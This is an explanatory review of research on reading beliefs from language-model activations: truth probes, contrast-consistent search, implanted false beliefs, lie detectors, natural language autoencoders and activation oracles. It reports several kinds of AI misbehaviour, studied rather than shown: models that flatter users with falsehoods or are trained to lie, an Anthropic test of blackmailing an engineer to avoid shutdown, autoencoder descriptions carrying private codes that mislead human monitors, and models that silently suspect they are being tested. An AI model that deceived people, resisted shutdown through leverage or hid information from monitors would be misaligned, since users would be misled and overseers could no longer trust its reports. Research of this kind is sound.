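Suppose each activation has two numbers. The first is 1 if the model treats a statement as true and 0 if it doesn't. The second is 1 if the statement is a popular saying and 0 otherwise. The model has picked up the common misconception that bats are blind.

| Statement | In the world | In the model | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | True | Believed | (1, 0) |
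| Eight is larger than five | True | Believed | (1, 0) |
| Paris is in Spain | False | Disbelieved | (0, 0) |
| Five is larger than eight | False | Disbelieved | (0, 0) |
| Bats are blind | False | Believed | (1, 1) |

A simple way to find a direction is to subtract the average activation of the false statements from the average of the true ones. For the first four statements, this gives (1, 0), which measures only belief. Adding "Bats are blind" changes the average for false statements to (1/3, 1/3), so the direction becomes (2/3, −1/3). The true statements now score 2/3, the two ordinary falsehoods score 0 and the bat statement scores 1/3. A cut-off halfway between the average scores for true and false statements, at about 0.39, sorts all five correctly.

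This probe is 100% accurate about the world but gets the model's belief about bats wrong. The direction (1, 0) captures the model's beliefs correctly, although it matches only four of the five labels.

Suppose a second model represents "Bats are blind" as false but repeats the saying to please its users. Its output is the same as the first model's, but its activation for the statement is (0, 1). Developers want truth probes largely to tell such models apart, because the first is mistaken and the second is misleading people. The direction (1, 0) gives the first model a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. The more accurate probe gives them 1/3 and −1/3, both below its cut-off, so it classifies both as disbelieving the saying.

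### Searching for truth without labels

One response is to do without labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, worried that models trained on human text and ratings would repeat errors that people can't detect. People couldn't supply correct labels in such cases either. But a model's representation of truth should obey some simple logic, since the answer to a clear question can't be both yes and no. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), looks for a direction in the model's activations that obeys this logic.

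The method turns each question into a pair of statements, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No". It subtracts the average activation of all the "Yes" statements from each of them, and does the same for the "No" statements, because otherwise a probe could succeed just by detecting the last word. It then trains a linear probe to make the sum of two penalties as small as possible:

- consistency loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]²
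- confidence loss = min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

*p*(yes) is the probability the probe gives to the "Yes" statement, and *p*(no) is the probability it gives to the "No" statement. If these are 0.9 and 0.2, the consistency loss is 0.01 and the confidence loss is 0.04. A probe that gave every statement 0.5 would have a consistency loss of 0 but a confidence loss of 0.25.

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on ten sets of questions. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers, after a correction for favouring one answer, and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. They then tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This reduced the accuracy of one model's answers from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. Burns and colleagues regarded their results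 as a proof of concept that external ground truth "may not actually be necessary".

The two penalties don't determine which end of the direction means "true", so the experimenters still used labels for the small step of choosing the more accurate end. They note that conjunctions could settle this without labels. If half of a set of unrelated statements are true, only about a quarter of the pairs joined by "and" will be true, so the end that becomes less common among the pairs should be the one that means "true".

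### Other things that are consistent

The method assumes that few other properties obey the same logic. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions obeys it. For example, a probe could give the "Yes" statement 1 and the "No" statement 0 when the question has an even number of letters, and the reverse when it has an odd number. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so both penalties are zero.

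The proof shows that such probes exist, but not that training would find them or that a linear probe could compute them. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested CCS on classifying film reviews as positive or negative. They added the word "Banana" to a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. CCS did no better than chance at classifying the reviews, and in many runs it identified the added word 100% of the time.

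A more realistic version added the opinion of a character called Alice, again chosen at random. The probes learned to predict Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In another experiment, the prompt explained that Alice always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes then predicted Alice's answer on such texts, although she had not yet given it.

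Even "Alice's opinion" may be the wrong label for what these probes found. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe in the film-review experiment might only detect whether the two judgements in the prompt, Alice's and the one at the end, use the same word. Both explanations fit the results, and under either one, the probe had not found what the model knew about the review.

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the implicit assumption that knowledge is the most prominent difference left once the method has removed the one between "Yes" and "No". Adding more logical requirements may not help much. A model can predict internet text more easily if it represents what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and each of these sets of beliefs may be fairly consistent. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have trouble telling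 such beliefs from the model's own. They don't think labels solve the problem either, because nobody has a well-defined procedure for establishing what a model knows, as opposed to what people know.

### The word "not"

Probes trained with labels had already failed to generalize to negated sentences. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on statements such as "Penguins can fly" and reported high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that Azaria and Mitchell's data contained no negations. On a set of common facts, adding sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly" reduced accuracy from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even when the probes had some training on other negated sentences. The probes had relied on something that correlated with truth only in the original sentences.

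Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, suggest that a probe trained to detect truth could instead be detecting how closely the model associates two things, such as Beijing and China. In sentences of the form "The city of Beijing is in China", closely associated pairs make true statements, but when "not" is added, they make false ones. Training a probe on both kinds of sentence removes this shortcut, because association then goes with truth in one half of the data and with falsehood in the other.

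The tests used the LLaMA-2 family of models and simple statements that the models very probably understood. Training probes on statements and their opposites improved accuracy on other subjects. In the two larger models, for instance, probes trained only on comparisons between numbers were more than 95% accurate on statements about what Spanish words mean. Probes trained to tell likely from unlikely text did worse than chance on some sets of statements, so the truth probes were not just measuring how probable a sentence was.

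Marks and Tegmark also moved activations along the directions they had found. They showed a model statements about Spanish words and asked it to label each one "TRUE" or "FALSE". They measured an edit's effect on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means that the model labels false statements "TRUE" as confidently as it does true ones. Suppose the probability of "TRUE" minus the probability of "FALSE" averages 0.8 for true statements and −0.8 for false ones. An edit that raises the average for false statements to 0.56 closes 1.36 of the gap of 1.6, so its effect is 0.85. In the 13-billion-parameter model, a direction found by subtracting averages, using sentences about cities and their negations, had an effect of 0.85. The direction from an ordinary linear probe trained on the same data had an effect of 0.33.

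This is good evidence that the model uses the direction when it judges statements. However, the direction that separates likely from unlikely text had an effect of 0.70 in the same model, even though it classified statements badly. Marks and Tegmark could not explain this result. Every statement they could safely label as true was also commonly believed and verifiable, and they acknowledge that such simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate truth from those two properties.

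### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein responded to these failures by proposing four standards for deciding whether an internal state is like a belief. A state can meet each standard to varying degrees.

- Accuracy: what the decoder reads from the state is mostly true, on subjects where researchers expect the model to be right.
- Coherence: the readings roughly obey logic and probability, and rephrasing a statement doesn't change them. "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "The dog is to the left of the cup" should get the same reading.
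- Uniformity: one way of decoding works for different subjects, such as cities and numbers.
- Use: the model relies on the state, as it would on a belief, to decide what to output.

Azaria and Mitchell relied on accuracy alone, and Burns and colleagues mostly on coherence. Uniformity, the requirement that a model track truth in the same way across subjects, is partly a matter of convenience. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that a model that tracked truth differently for each subject would still have beliefs in some sense, but researchers would find those beliefs hard to read. Marks and Tegmark's results give some evidence against strong uniformity, because the directions they found for statements and their negations sometimes differed.

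It can be difficult to test whether a model uses an internal state as a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that has to choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple on a rainy day. If a researcher pushes the model's activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood and the model then chooses the newspaper, it was probably using that state as a belief. But true beliefs also help a model that is trying to deceive people, and such a model may give worse answers when it is better informed. Use is still hard to drop as a standard for belief, because nearly every theory of belief involves dispositions to act as well as internal representations, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out.

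Accuracy is the only one of the four requirements that compares the state with the world, so someone who thinks a state's role inside the model fixes its content could ask why accuracy is included. Herrmann and Levinstein include it mainly because beliefs should help explain why a model performs well, and true beliefs explain this better than false ones. They considered requiring only that a model's beliefs be reasonable given its training text. They accept that this might be more appealing philosophically, since someone who controlled that text could trick the model into having terrible beliefs, but they chose accuracy because it is much easier to test.

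### Must a believer be mostly right?

Herrmann and Levinstein also connect accuracy with the principle of charity, which the philosopher Donald Davidson applied to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language. In outline, the argument is:

1. An interpreter has to work out what the speaker's words mean and what the speaker believes at the same time.
2. She can make a start only by assuming that the speaker is mostly right about plain matters, such as whether it is raining.
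3. If no interpretation makes the speaker mostly right about such things, she has no basis for attributing any particular beliefs.
4. So anything that has beliefs has mostly true ones about plain matters.

The step from 3 to 4 is the weakest, because the first three steps concern what an interpreter can find out, while the conclusion concerns what the speaker's beliefs are like. A defender could reply that having a belief is just being interpretable in this way. Fodor would have disagreed. He said that all the beliefs of Winograd's program were false because its blocks did not exist. The defender might answer that the program's beliefs were about simulated blocks and were mostly true.

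Even if the argument works, it doesn't justify choosing the probe with the highest score. The probe that perfectly followed the model's beliefs about horses scored only 90%, which is accurate enough to satisfy the principle of charity. Accuracy should therefore be one of the standards, but only as a minimum. This fits Herrmann and Levinstein, who ask only for "reasonably accurate" readings.

David Lewis's version of the principle is more useful for finding a model's mistakes. He thought an interpreter should also attribute to the subject the errors she would have made herself with the subject's evidence and training. For a language model, the evidence is mostly its training text. If most of the text about bats repeats the saying, then on Lewis's version the model probably believes it. A researcher who followed Lewis would need to know what the training text contained about bats as well as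 whether bats can see.

### Facts that researchers implant

Researchers can now control what a model is wrong about. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant 24 false beliefs in Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. These ranged from plausible news stories to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F rather than 350°F. For each claim, they had another model write many kinds of documents that took the claim for granted, then trained Llama on 40,000 of them mixed with ordinary web text. They compared this method with a persuasive prompt and a direct edit of the weights.

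The tests of behaviour checked whether a model relied on the claim when the question didn't mention it, for example when writing code for a smart oven. They also checked whether the model kept to the claim when another model argued against it, or when it was told in a prompt that it had been "finetuned on something false". Models trained on documents usually passed both, except on the most implausible claims. Models given a persuasive prompt relied on the claim but often gave it up under pressure, and editing the weights mostly failed.

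Slocum and colleagues then applied truth probes that they had trained on ordinary true and false statements. In models trained on documents, the probes usually classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false, though not for the most implausible claims. This is probably the best evidence that researchers can use labels about the world to find a state that follows belief. The probes learned from correct labels, but they classified statements about cakes according to the model's new false belief.

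However, the persuasive prompts reversed the readings almost as well, even though the prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged. The probes may therefore detect the claims a model is currently going along with, whether or not it would defend them. It can also be unclear which claims a model would defend. For example, one model used the inverse cube law to solve physics problems but identified it as an error when asked to criticise a text.

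A second kind of probe shows how labels can mislead. Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones in a smaller model, and also used 20 facts they had not implanted. They trained each probe to separate true from false on 59 of these 60 topics and tested it on the one left out. In this experiment the training examples included the implanted falsehoods, labelled "false", as "Bats are blind" was in the second version of the toy probe. The probes recognised most of the implanted falsehoods. They missed all the false claims about events after the model's original training data ended, and three of the five about earlier events.

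Slocum and colleagues warn against concluding that the model secretly disbelieved every claim the probes caught, because a model might represent a claim differently for reasons unrelated to disbelief. When they examined one of these probes, they found that it relied partly on features for how normal a text seemed. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, so the probe may have been detecting a trace of those documents, much as the toy probe detected popular sayings.

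These experiments depend on facts from outside the network, most importantly facts about its training. Slocum and colleagues could tell that a reading of "true" for the 450°F claim was a success only because they knew which documents they had trained the model on. If they had checked the claim against a cookbook instead, they would have counted the same reading as an error.

### Playing Darwin

A model that plays Charles Darwin will say that a luminous aether carries light, since people in his time thought so. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) tested whether such role-playing changes what the model represents as true. For each of 15 historical characters, they wrote 120 false statements that the character would have accepted and 120 on similar topics that the character would have rejected. Because all of them are false, a probe that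 tracked only truth would treat the two groups alike.

They measured changes on a scale where a model's average false statement scores 0 and its average true statement scores 1. They also had the model assert each false claim, challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and recorded how often it defended the claim. Finally, they asked questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training.

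| Training | Rise in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Examples of the character's answers | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper training on the character's outlook | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Harmful advice ("emergent misalignment") | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others because it uses different false statements, including denials of historical atrocities. In emergent misalignment, training on a narrow set of bad answers makes a model behave badly in many other areas. This training changed the probe readings more than training designed to give a model a character did. Models trained on a character's answers played the character fluently but usually gave up its false beliefs when challenged.

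Sturgeon and colleagues caution that their probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is rather than whether the model believes it. This is a serious concern here because the beliefs of educated Victorians tend to sound more plausible than other falsehoods. The models' behaviour provides some reassurance. They defended about 7% of statements whose probe scores were one standard deviation below average, and about 27% of those one standard deviation above. The correlation is weak, at 0.21, but it was positive for 14 of the 15 characters.

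Training can also move the truth direction itself. Sturgeon and colleagues compared the directions before and after training by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The cosine was about 0.58 after emergent misalignment and averaged 0.40 after the deeper character training. They therefore trained a new probe on each altered model, again using labels for ordinary facts. For emergent misalignment, the old probe showed rises at least as large as the new one did. For the deeper character training, only the new probes showed that the models had become less confident of modern truths that the character would have rejected. These models also denied modern truths more often, which supports the new probes' readings.

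### Random characters and corrupted conclusions

A probe can match the labels well and still respond to things that should not affect a belief. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) put one statement before another and measured how the first changed the probe's reading of the second. For example, "Four children are playing in some water" should raise the probability of "The children are wet". They then replaced the first statement with random characters and compared the two effects. If the real statement moves a reading from 0.5 to 0.8 and the random characters move it from 0.5 to 0.7, the error is 0.2/0.3, or about 0.67.

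One probe on a model with 7 billion parameters was 93% accurate on school science questions, but its error was 1.04, meaning that random characters moved its readings about as much as relevant information did. Its accuracy alone would not have revealed this problem. When the experimenters included the extra statements in the probe's training data, its accuracy rose to 96% and its error fell to 0.52. Moving the first statement's activation along one of the directions changed the reading of the second statement in the expected way, by up to about ten percentage points, so the directions had some meaning.

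Calculating this error doesn't require knowing whether any of the statements is true. Schouten and colleagues only needed to know that random characters are irrelevant to whether children are wet. The cause of the failure is unclear, because the direction may mix belief with something else, or the model's own estimates may shift for bad reasons.

Plausibility explains part of the success of some other probes. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half were valid, and each of the others contained one change that made it invalid. The model answered "YES" every time, but a probe on its activations ranked a random valid conclusion above a random invalid one 96% of the time.

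The experimenters then removed the premises. Nobody can tell whether a conclusion follows without them, but a probe still scored 0.82, presumably because many of the altered conclusions sounded odd. It was easiest to separate validity from oddness when the change swapped who did what, as in "the nurse called the doctor" and "the doctor called the nurse". For these swaps, the probe scored 0.92 with the premises and only 0.59 without them.

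Most of what the probe found was also available from the model's output scores. Before answering, the model gives one score to "YES" and another to "NO", and the "YES" score minus the "NO" score ranked the conclusions correctly 89% of the time. This difference was always positive, so the model always answered "YES". If valid conclusions typically had a difference of 6 and invalid ones a difference of 3, for example, moving the cut-off from 0 to 4.5 would separate them. Moving the real cut-off raised the model's accuracy from 50% to 81%, and the only external fact this required was that half of the conclusions were valid. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's advantage over the difference in scores shrank to 0.008.

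When models wrote their own conclusions, ten visible features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness about as well as probes did, or better. So researchers can't assume that a model is hiding a belief just because a probe succeeds where the model's answers fail. Villuri and colleagues recommend comparing probes with the model's output scores first. These results come from small models and artificial tasks, with no incentive for the models to deceive.

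### Where the labels should come from

Researchers searching without labels have not been able to distinguish the truth from Alice's opinion, so they currently need labels to find a truth direction. But the labels need to cover only statements that the model almost certainly gets right, as Marks and Tegmark's did. For those statements, labels for what is true also show what the model believes. A researcher who adds harder statements to improve the probe may include some that the model gets wrong, and would then be training the probe on labels that contradict the model's beliefs.

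Easy statements can't show whether the probe has found belief, common opinion or plausibility, because all three agree on them. To test the probe on statements the model gets wrong, the researcher needs independent evidence of what the model believes. She could get it from the training record, as Slocum and colleagues did, or from behaviour. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) counts a model as having a belief if its answers to several related questions agree, and larger models pass this test more often. Like Chalmers's test for false beliefs, this test assumes the answers are sincere.

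Researchers test lie detectors on models that they have trained to lie, but *Did you lie?* (2026) found that many of these models don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If a detector finds no lie in such a model, it may have missed one, or the model may be sincere. The experimenters therefore built 13 models whose hidden beliefs they could confirm in the models' written reasoning. Every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that lied because of a prompt. Only a judge that read the written reasoning still did well, with an average accuracy of 82% across lies and honest answers. The comparison somewhat favored this judge, because the experimenters had chosen models whose beliefs showed up in their written reasoning.

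## Decoders that translate activations into text and check themselves

Researchers could test the truth probes and lie detectors in the last section only where they already knew the answers from general knowledge, training documents or a model's written reasoning. A natural language autoencoder seems to work without known answers. It describes an activation in English and then scores the description, without anyone having to know what the activation represents. If a high score showed that a description was true, researchers could decode a model's states without checking anything outside the model.

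### From activation to text and back

Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built autoencoders of this kind for three of Anthropic's Claude models. Each one consists of two altered copies of the model under study. It works like this:

1. The researchers run the original model on some text and save an activation *h* from one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
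2. The first copy, the verbalizer, gets a prompt that asks it to describe an activation. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers put *h* where the numbers for that token would normally go. The verbalizer then writes a description *z*, made up of a few short snippets.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, has only the layers up to the one that *h* came from. It receives *z*, but not *h* or the original text, and outputs its own version of the activation, AR(*z*).

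Training tries to make the following loss as small as possible:

E‖*h* − AR(*z*)‖²

This is the squared distance between the original and rebuilt activations, averaged over many activations and descriptions. Suppose *h* is (0.6, 0.8) and the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6). The squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. To judge whether this is small, the researchers compare it with the squared distance from *h* to the average activation, which is the best guess without a description. If the average activation is (0.4, 0.4), that distance is 0.2² + 0.4² = 0.20. If these distances were typical, the descriptions would explain 1 − 0.08/0.20 = 0.6 of the variance. The Claude autoencoders reached between 0.6 and 0.8.

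The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbalizer writes descriptions and learns by reinforcement, which makes it more likely to write the ones that led to a good reconstruction.

The loss doesn't require *z* to be readable. In early experiments, some autoencoders drifted into garbled text even while their scores rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both copies on summaries first. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and had another Claude model list what a language model would be "thinking about" at each point. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. After this stage alone, the reconstructions explained 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Later training penalized the verbalizer for straying far from the way it wrote at the start.

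So the method uses external facts, although it needs no labels once the main training begins. Claude wrote the summaries from the texts, and those summaries first connected the verbalizer's words with activations. After that, only the reconstruction score and the penalty keep the words from losing their usual meanings.

### True themes and false details

Anyone can compare a description with the text that produced the activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a language model to check many claims this way. False claims were common. One description of a passage about Korean historical records, for example, named a source that the passage never mentioned. The rate of false claims stayed about the same throughout training, even though the reconstructions improved.

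Descriptions were right about a text's theme more often than about names or quotations, and claims that appeared at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim also tended to worsen the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, warns that descriptions could be just as wrong about a model's reasoning, where the original text can't be used to catch the error. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested one such description by intervention. They gave Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The description at the line break already mentioned a rabbit, which suggested that the model had planned its rhyme. The researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit"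 to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both versions through the reconstructor, scaled the difference between the results, and added it to the model's activation at the line break.

The edit worked about half the time: the second line ended in "mouse" or "house" instead of "rabbit". Some of the new lines were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". Replacing the activation outright with the reconstruction of the edited description had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked consistently on an older model, Claude Haiku 3.5, at a layer where earlier research had located the planning.

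These results suggest that the description identified something that affects the rhyme. But the added vector might make the word "mouse" more likely anywhere, so the researchers also tried an edit whose words would not appear in the output. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number while its instructions contained a formula that rewarded even ones, and it almost always gave an even number. When they changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way, the model gave odd numbers much more often.

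Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think this description captured a belief about the reward. Šekrst and Geld suggest a weaker reading, in which the edit works like telling the model in a new prompt that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the state affects the model's choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a representation of the instructions or just a tendency towards certain answers. The effect also depended on small details of the prompt, and the researchers could not reproduce the set-up through Claude's public interface.

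### Oracles trained on known answers

An activation oracle answers questions about activations instead of describing them freely. For example, a researcher might insert activations from a film review and ask "Is this a positive sentiment?" In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained oracles on about a million examples. Some, taken from LatentQA, asked about a model's hidden instructions. Others asked yes-or-no questions about a text, or asked the oracle to predict the words just before or after the activations. In every case, the correct answer came from the text or from someone who had labelled it, so oracles rely on external facts throughout their training, much as probes do.

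Researchers can train an oracle only on questions they can already answer, and have to hope that it also works on other questions. Karvonen and colleagues found that an oracle often gives wrong answers and doesn't indicate when it is unsure. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also trained oracles, and found that rewording a question could change their accuracy by about ten percentage points. One of these oracles, given activations from a request about bypassing electronic locks, invented an explanation about making a brand name memorable.

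A question can also suggest its own answer. If a researcher asks whether a model represents the user as Russian, an oracle might answer yes because that is a plausible guess. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore give more weight to an autoencoder's description that mentions Russian unprompted. This seems right, although the autoencoder is also open to suggestion, because it learned what kinds of things to mention from Claude's summaries.

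### What the reconstruction score can miss

Šekrst and Geld object that a description can identify an activation without being true of it. In their imaginary example, a description claims that a state responds to apologetic words such as "sorry" and that the model uses this state to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the mention of apologetic words to rebuild the activation. Replacing the claim about bad news with one about guessing the reader's social class would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the rebuilt activation. An intervention could test the claim about bad news, since removing a state with that role should make the model blunter.

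The deletion experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues supports them. False claims related to the text mattered more to the reconstruction than unrelated ones. We would expect this if the score depends on how close the words come to the right region of activation space, and true claims do better mainly because they tend to come closest.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) measured how many specific claims the reconstruction score depends on. It tested a publicly released autoencoder for the language model Qwen2.5-7B, whose reconstructions scored 0.84 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Dingeto changed one claim at a time to a false alternative and ran the reconstructor again. Of 1,517 claims, only about 2% lowered the score by more than 0.05 when changed, and about 4% lowered it by more than 0.02.

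These figures are lower bounds, because the reconstructor is not very sensitive. In a related control, where the activation was known to encode a certain topic, the score identified the topic only 28% of the time. If the main test missed specific claims at the same rate, the true figure would still be low, at about 7.5% instead of 2%.

Most of the score seems to come from the gist. Paraphrasing the descriptions lowered it only from 0.84 to 0.75, but hiding their content words lowered it to 0.04. The details seem to be mostly missing from the activations, since probes recovered specific facts only about a third as well as the gist. The verbalizer apparently added details that the activation did not contain, and its training did little to discourage this.

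### Words that only the paired reconstructor can use

Dingeto found a different problem in small autoencoders trained on invented stories whose facts were all known. One description, shown in the table, scored 0.94 even though four of its five details were false.

| Detail | In the story | In the description | Fall in score when changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Mia | Mia | 0.01 |
| Place | Forest | Market | 0.10 |
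| Object | Compass | Mirror | 0.11 |
| Activity | Juggle | Paint | 0.14 |
| Thing found at the end | Bead | Shell | 0.00 |

The reconstructor needed the false words "market" and "mirror" to rebuild the activation, so the words carried information between the two models, but not their English meaning. The most striking case is "paint", because the story mentions painting only after the point where Dingeto took the activation. The word could not have described anything in that activation.

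Dingeto exposed these private codes by replacing the reconstructor with one that had not trained with the verbalizer. For the details where the original pair used a code, changing the word affected the reconstruction in 53% to 89% of cases before the swap and in 8% to 23% after it. Changing true words still affected the reconstruction after the swap. The swap requires no facts about the stories, but Dingeto needed those facts to know which words were false.

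Larger autoencoders may be less prone to this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased descriptions, shuffled their order and translated them into French, and the variance explained fell only slightly. This is good evidence against codes that depend on exact wording, but weaker evidence against a code in which "market" stands for a forest, because a French description would still contain a word for market.

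Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule out such codes. Suppose the verbalizer swapped the words "forest" and "market" in every description, and the reconstructor swapped them back before using them. The rebuilt activations and their scores would not change, but the descriptions would mislead a person reading them about forests and markets. The argument works for any consistent exchange of one text for another.

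The proof shows only that a wholesale exchange is possible, and initial training on English summaries makes one unlikely. But the effects of poor initial training can persist. Denamganaï cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner first trained an autoencoder on implausible descriptions. By the end of training, it explained 0.68 of the variance, compared with 0.70 for a standard autoencoder, but only 0.7% of its claims were judged plausible, compared with 7.6% for the standard one.

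Denamganaï also tested what a reader can learn from the Qwen autoencoder's descriptions. A language model acting as judge received a description and nine short accounts of a conversation, only one of them true. When the other eight came from different conversations, the judge ranked the true account above a false one 86% of the time, counting ties as half. When the false accounts differed from the true one in only one or two details, the rate fell to 62%. Even with a description of the wrong conversation, the judge scored 56%, so the right description added little. With the transcript, it scored nearly 100%. An autoencoder for another model, Gemma, did somewhat better, but its descriptions still left most details unsettled.

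Dingeto's remedy is to change the model under study by training small probes alongside it to predict chosen facts. This pushes the model to keep those facts readable in its activations. In the invented stories, new verbalizers then stated the chosen facts correctly and the codes disappeared. In a larger model, Pythia-160M, 44% of the words that the verbalizer reported were true, compared with 6% without the extra training. A separate probe did better, ranking true claims above false ones about 96% of the time. The remedy brings labels back, because someone has to choose the facts in advance and supply the right answers. It also doesn't ensure that the model uses the facts its activations contain.

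### Whether verbalizers reveal more than the input

A description can be true and still add nothing to what a researcher could learn by reading the prompt. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) call information privileged if it can be obtained by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They re-examined a common test in which a verbalizer is given activations from a text that mentions a country and answers questions such as which currency the country uses.

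On Llama 3, a verbalizer trained on LatentQA averaged 0.64 across six kinds of question. The same language model also averaged 0.64 when it received the text and the question but no activations. On Ministral, using the text without activations scored 0.68, compared with 0.61 for the verbalizer. Li and colleagues also trained a model to rebuild the text from the activations, and answers based on the rebuilt text were about as accurate as the verbalizer's on most questions.

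None of this shows that the verbalizer failed to read the activations. A verbalizer that read them perfectly might get the same score, so the test can't distinguish between the two explanations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues similarly note that a language model that read the whole input would probably do well on their own measures of how informative descriptions are.

To separate the explanations, Li and colleagues gave the two models different knowledge. They invented people, each with a country, a favourite food and four other attributes, and trained some models on biographies of them. The prompts contained the person's name but not the answer. The table gives the accuracy of the verbalizer trained on LatentQA.

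| Which model learned the invented facts | Accuracy across the six attributes |
|---|---|
| Only the model under study | 0.00 on all six |
| Both models | 0.15 to 0.33 |
| Only the verbalizer | 0.12 to 0.45 |

The last row is the most worrying. The model under study had no information about these people, so a faithful verbalizer would have had no facts to report. The verbalizer tested often gave the answers from its own training instead. Some of these may have been correct by chance, because each attribute had at most ten possible values. Even so, the verbalizer was picking from a list that only it had learned. The first row used a version with more possible answers, which made chance matches less likely.

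Karvonen and colleagues replied with a similar test of their more broadly trained oracles. They trained models on facts about 100 invented people, but trained each oracle only on activations from the original model, so its training never included those facts. Given activations from the prompt "My name is" and a person's name, oracles for three open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, compared with about 5% for versions without oracle training. An oracle for Claude Haiku 3.5 reached 35%.

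The improvement suggests that oracles can recover some information that is in neither the prompt nor their own weights. Most of their answers were still wrong, but this may be partly because the activations of the models under study did not encode the facts reliably. Those models answered over 80% of open questions about the invented people correctly but did little better than chance on yes-or-no versions.

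Information about a model's own processing is harder to test, because the prompt doesn't contain the answer and nobody has taught it to the model. Denamganaï found a case where researchers can still work it out. Qwen2.5-7B answered multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is D. If the model answers B without the hint and D with it, the hint caused the answer. If the hint names B, the hint didn't cause the answer, because the model would have chosen B anyway. In both cases the transcript with the hint shows the model choosing the hinted answer, so researchers need the run without the hint to distinguish them.

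A linear probe could detect from the activations whether the hint had changed the model's answer. But the autoencoder's descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges who had only the descriptions recovered little of this information. The ground truth in this test came from running the model again, not from facts about the world. However, Denamganaï needed the correct answers to the questions for one control, because the hints that changed the model's answer pointed to wrong options, and a judge who knew the subject could have used that as a shortcut.

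### Measuring a belief that nobody can observe

One of Anthropic's safety tests examines whether a model will blackmail an engineer after learning that he is about to shut it down and is having an affair. If the model suspects a test, its restraint is weak evidence of how it would behave in a real company. Claude Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer. In one transcript, its written reasoning did not mention a test, but the autoencoder's descriptions of the model's activations included phrases such as "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

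The experimenters know that the scenario is a test, but that doesn't tell them whether the model believes it is. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tried to change the belief and checked whether their measurements changed with it. To measure awareness, they sampled 50 tokens from each response and produced a description for each token. They counted a response as aware if an automated grader labelled any of its 50 descriptions as referring to being tested. The grader's labels matched the researchers' judgement on 97% of 186 descriptions.

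They changed the model's circumstances in three ways:

- **Tests and real use.** Anthropic reports measured awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark, and 16% of the time in a test of whether the model would take destructive actions while coding. The figure for real conversations on Claude's website was under 1%. Of 16 tests, ten had rates above 5%, and in seven of those ten the model never wrote that it was being tested.
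- **Steering.** The researchers subtracted activations for an ordinary prompt from activations for one stating that the model was being tested. Adding this difference raised measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness on all six.
- **More realistic prompts.** They had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven tests to look more like real requests. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, although some of the falls were small enough to be noise.

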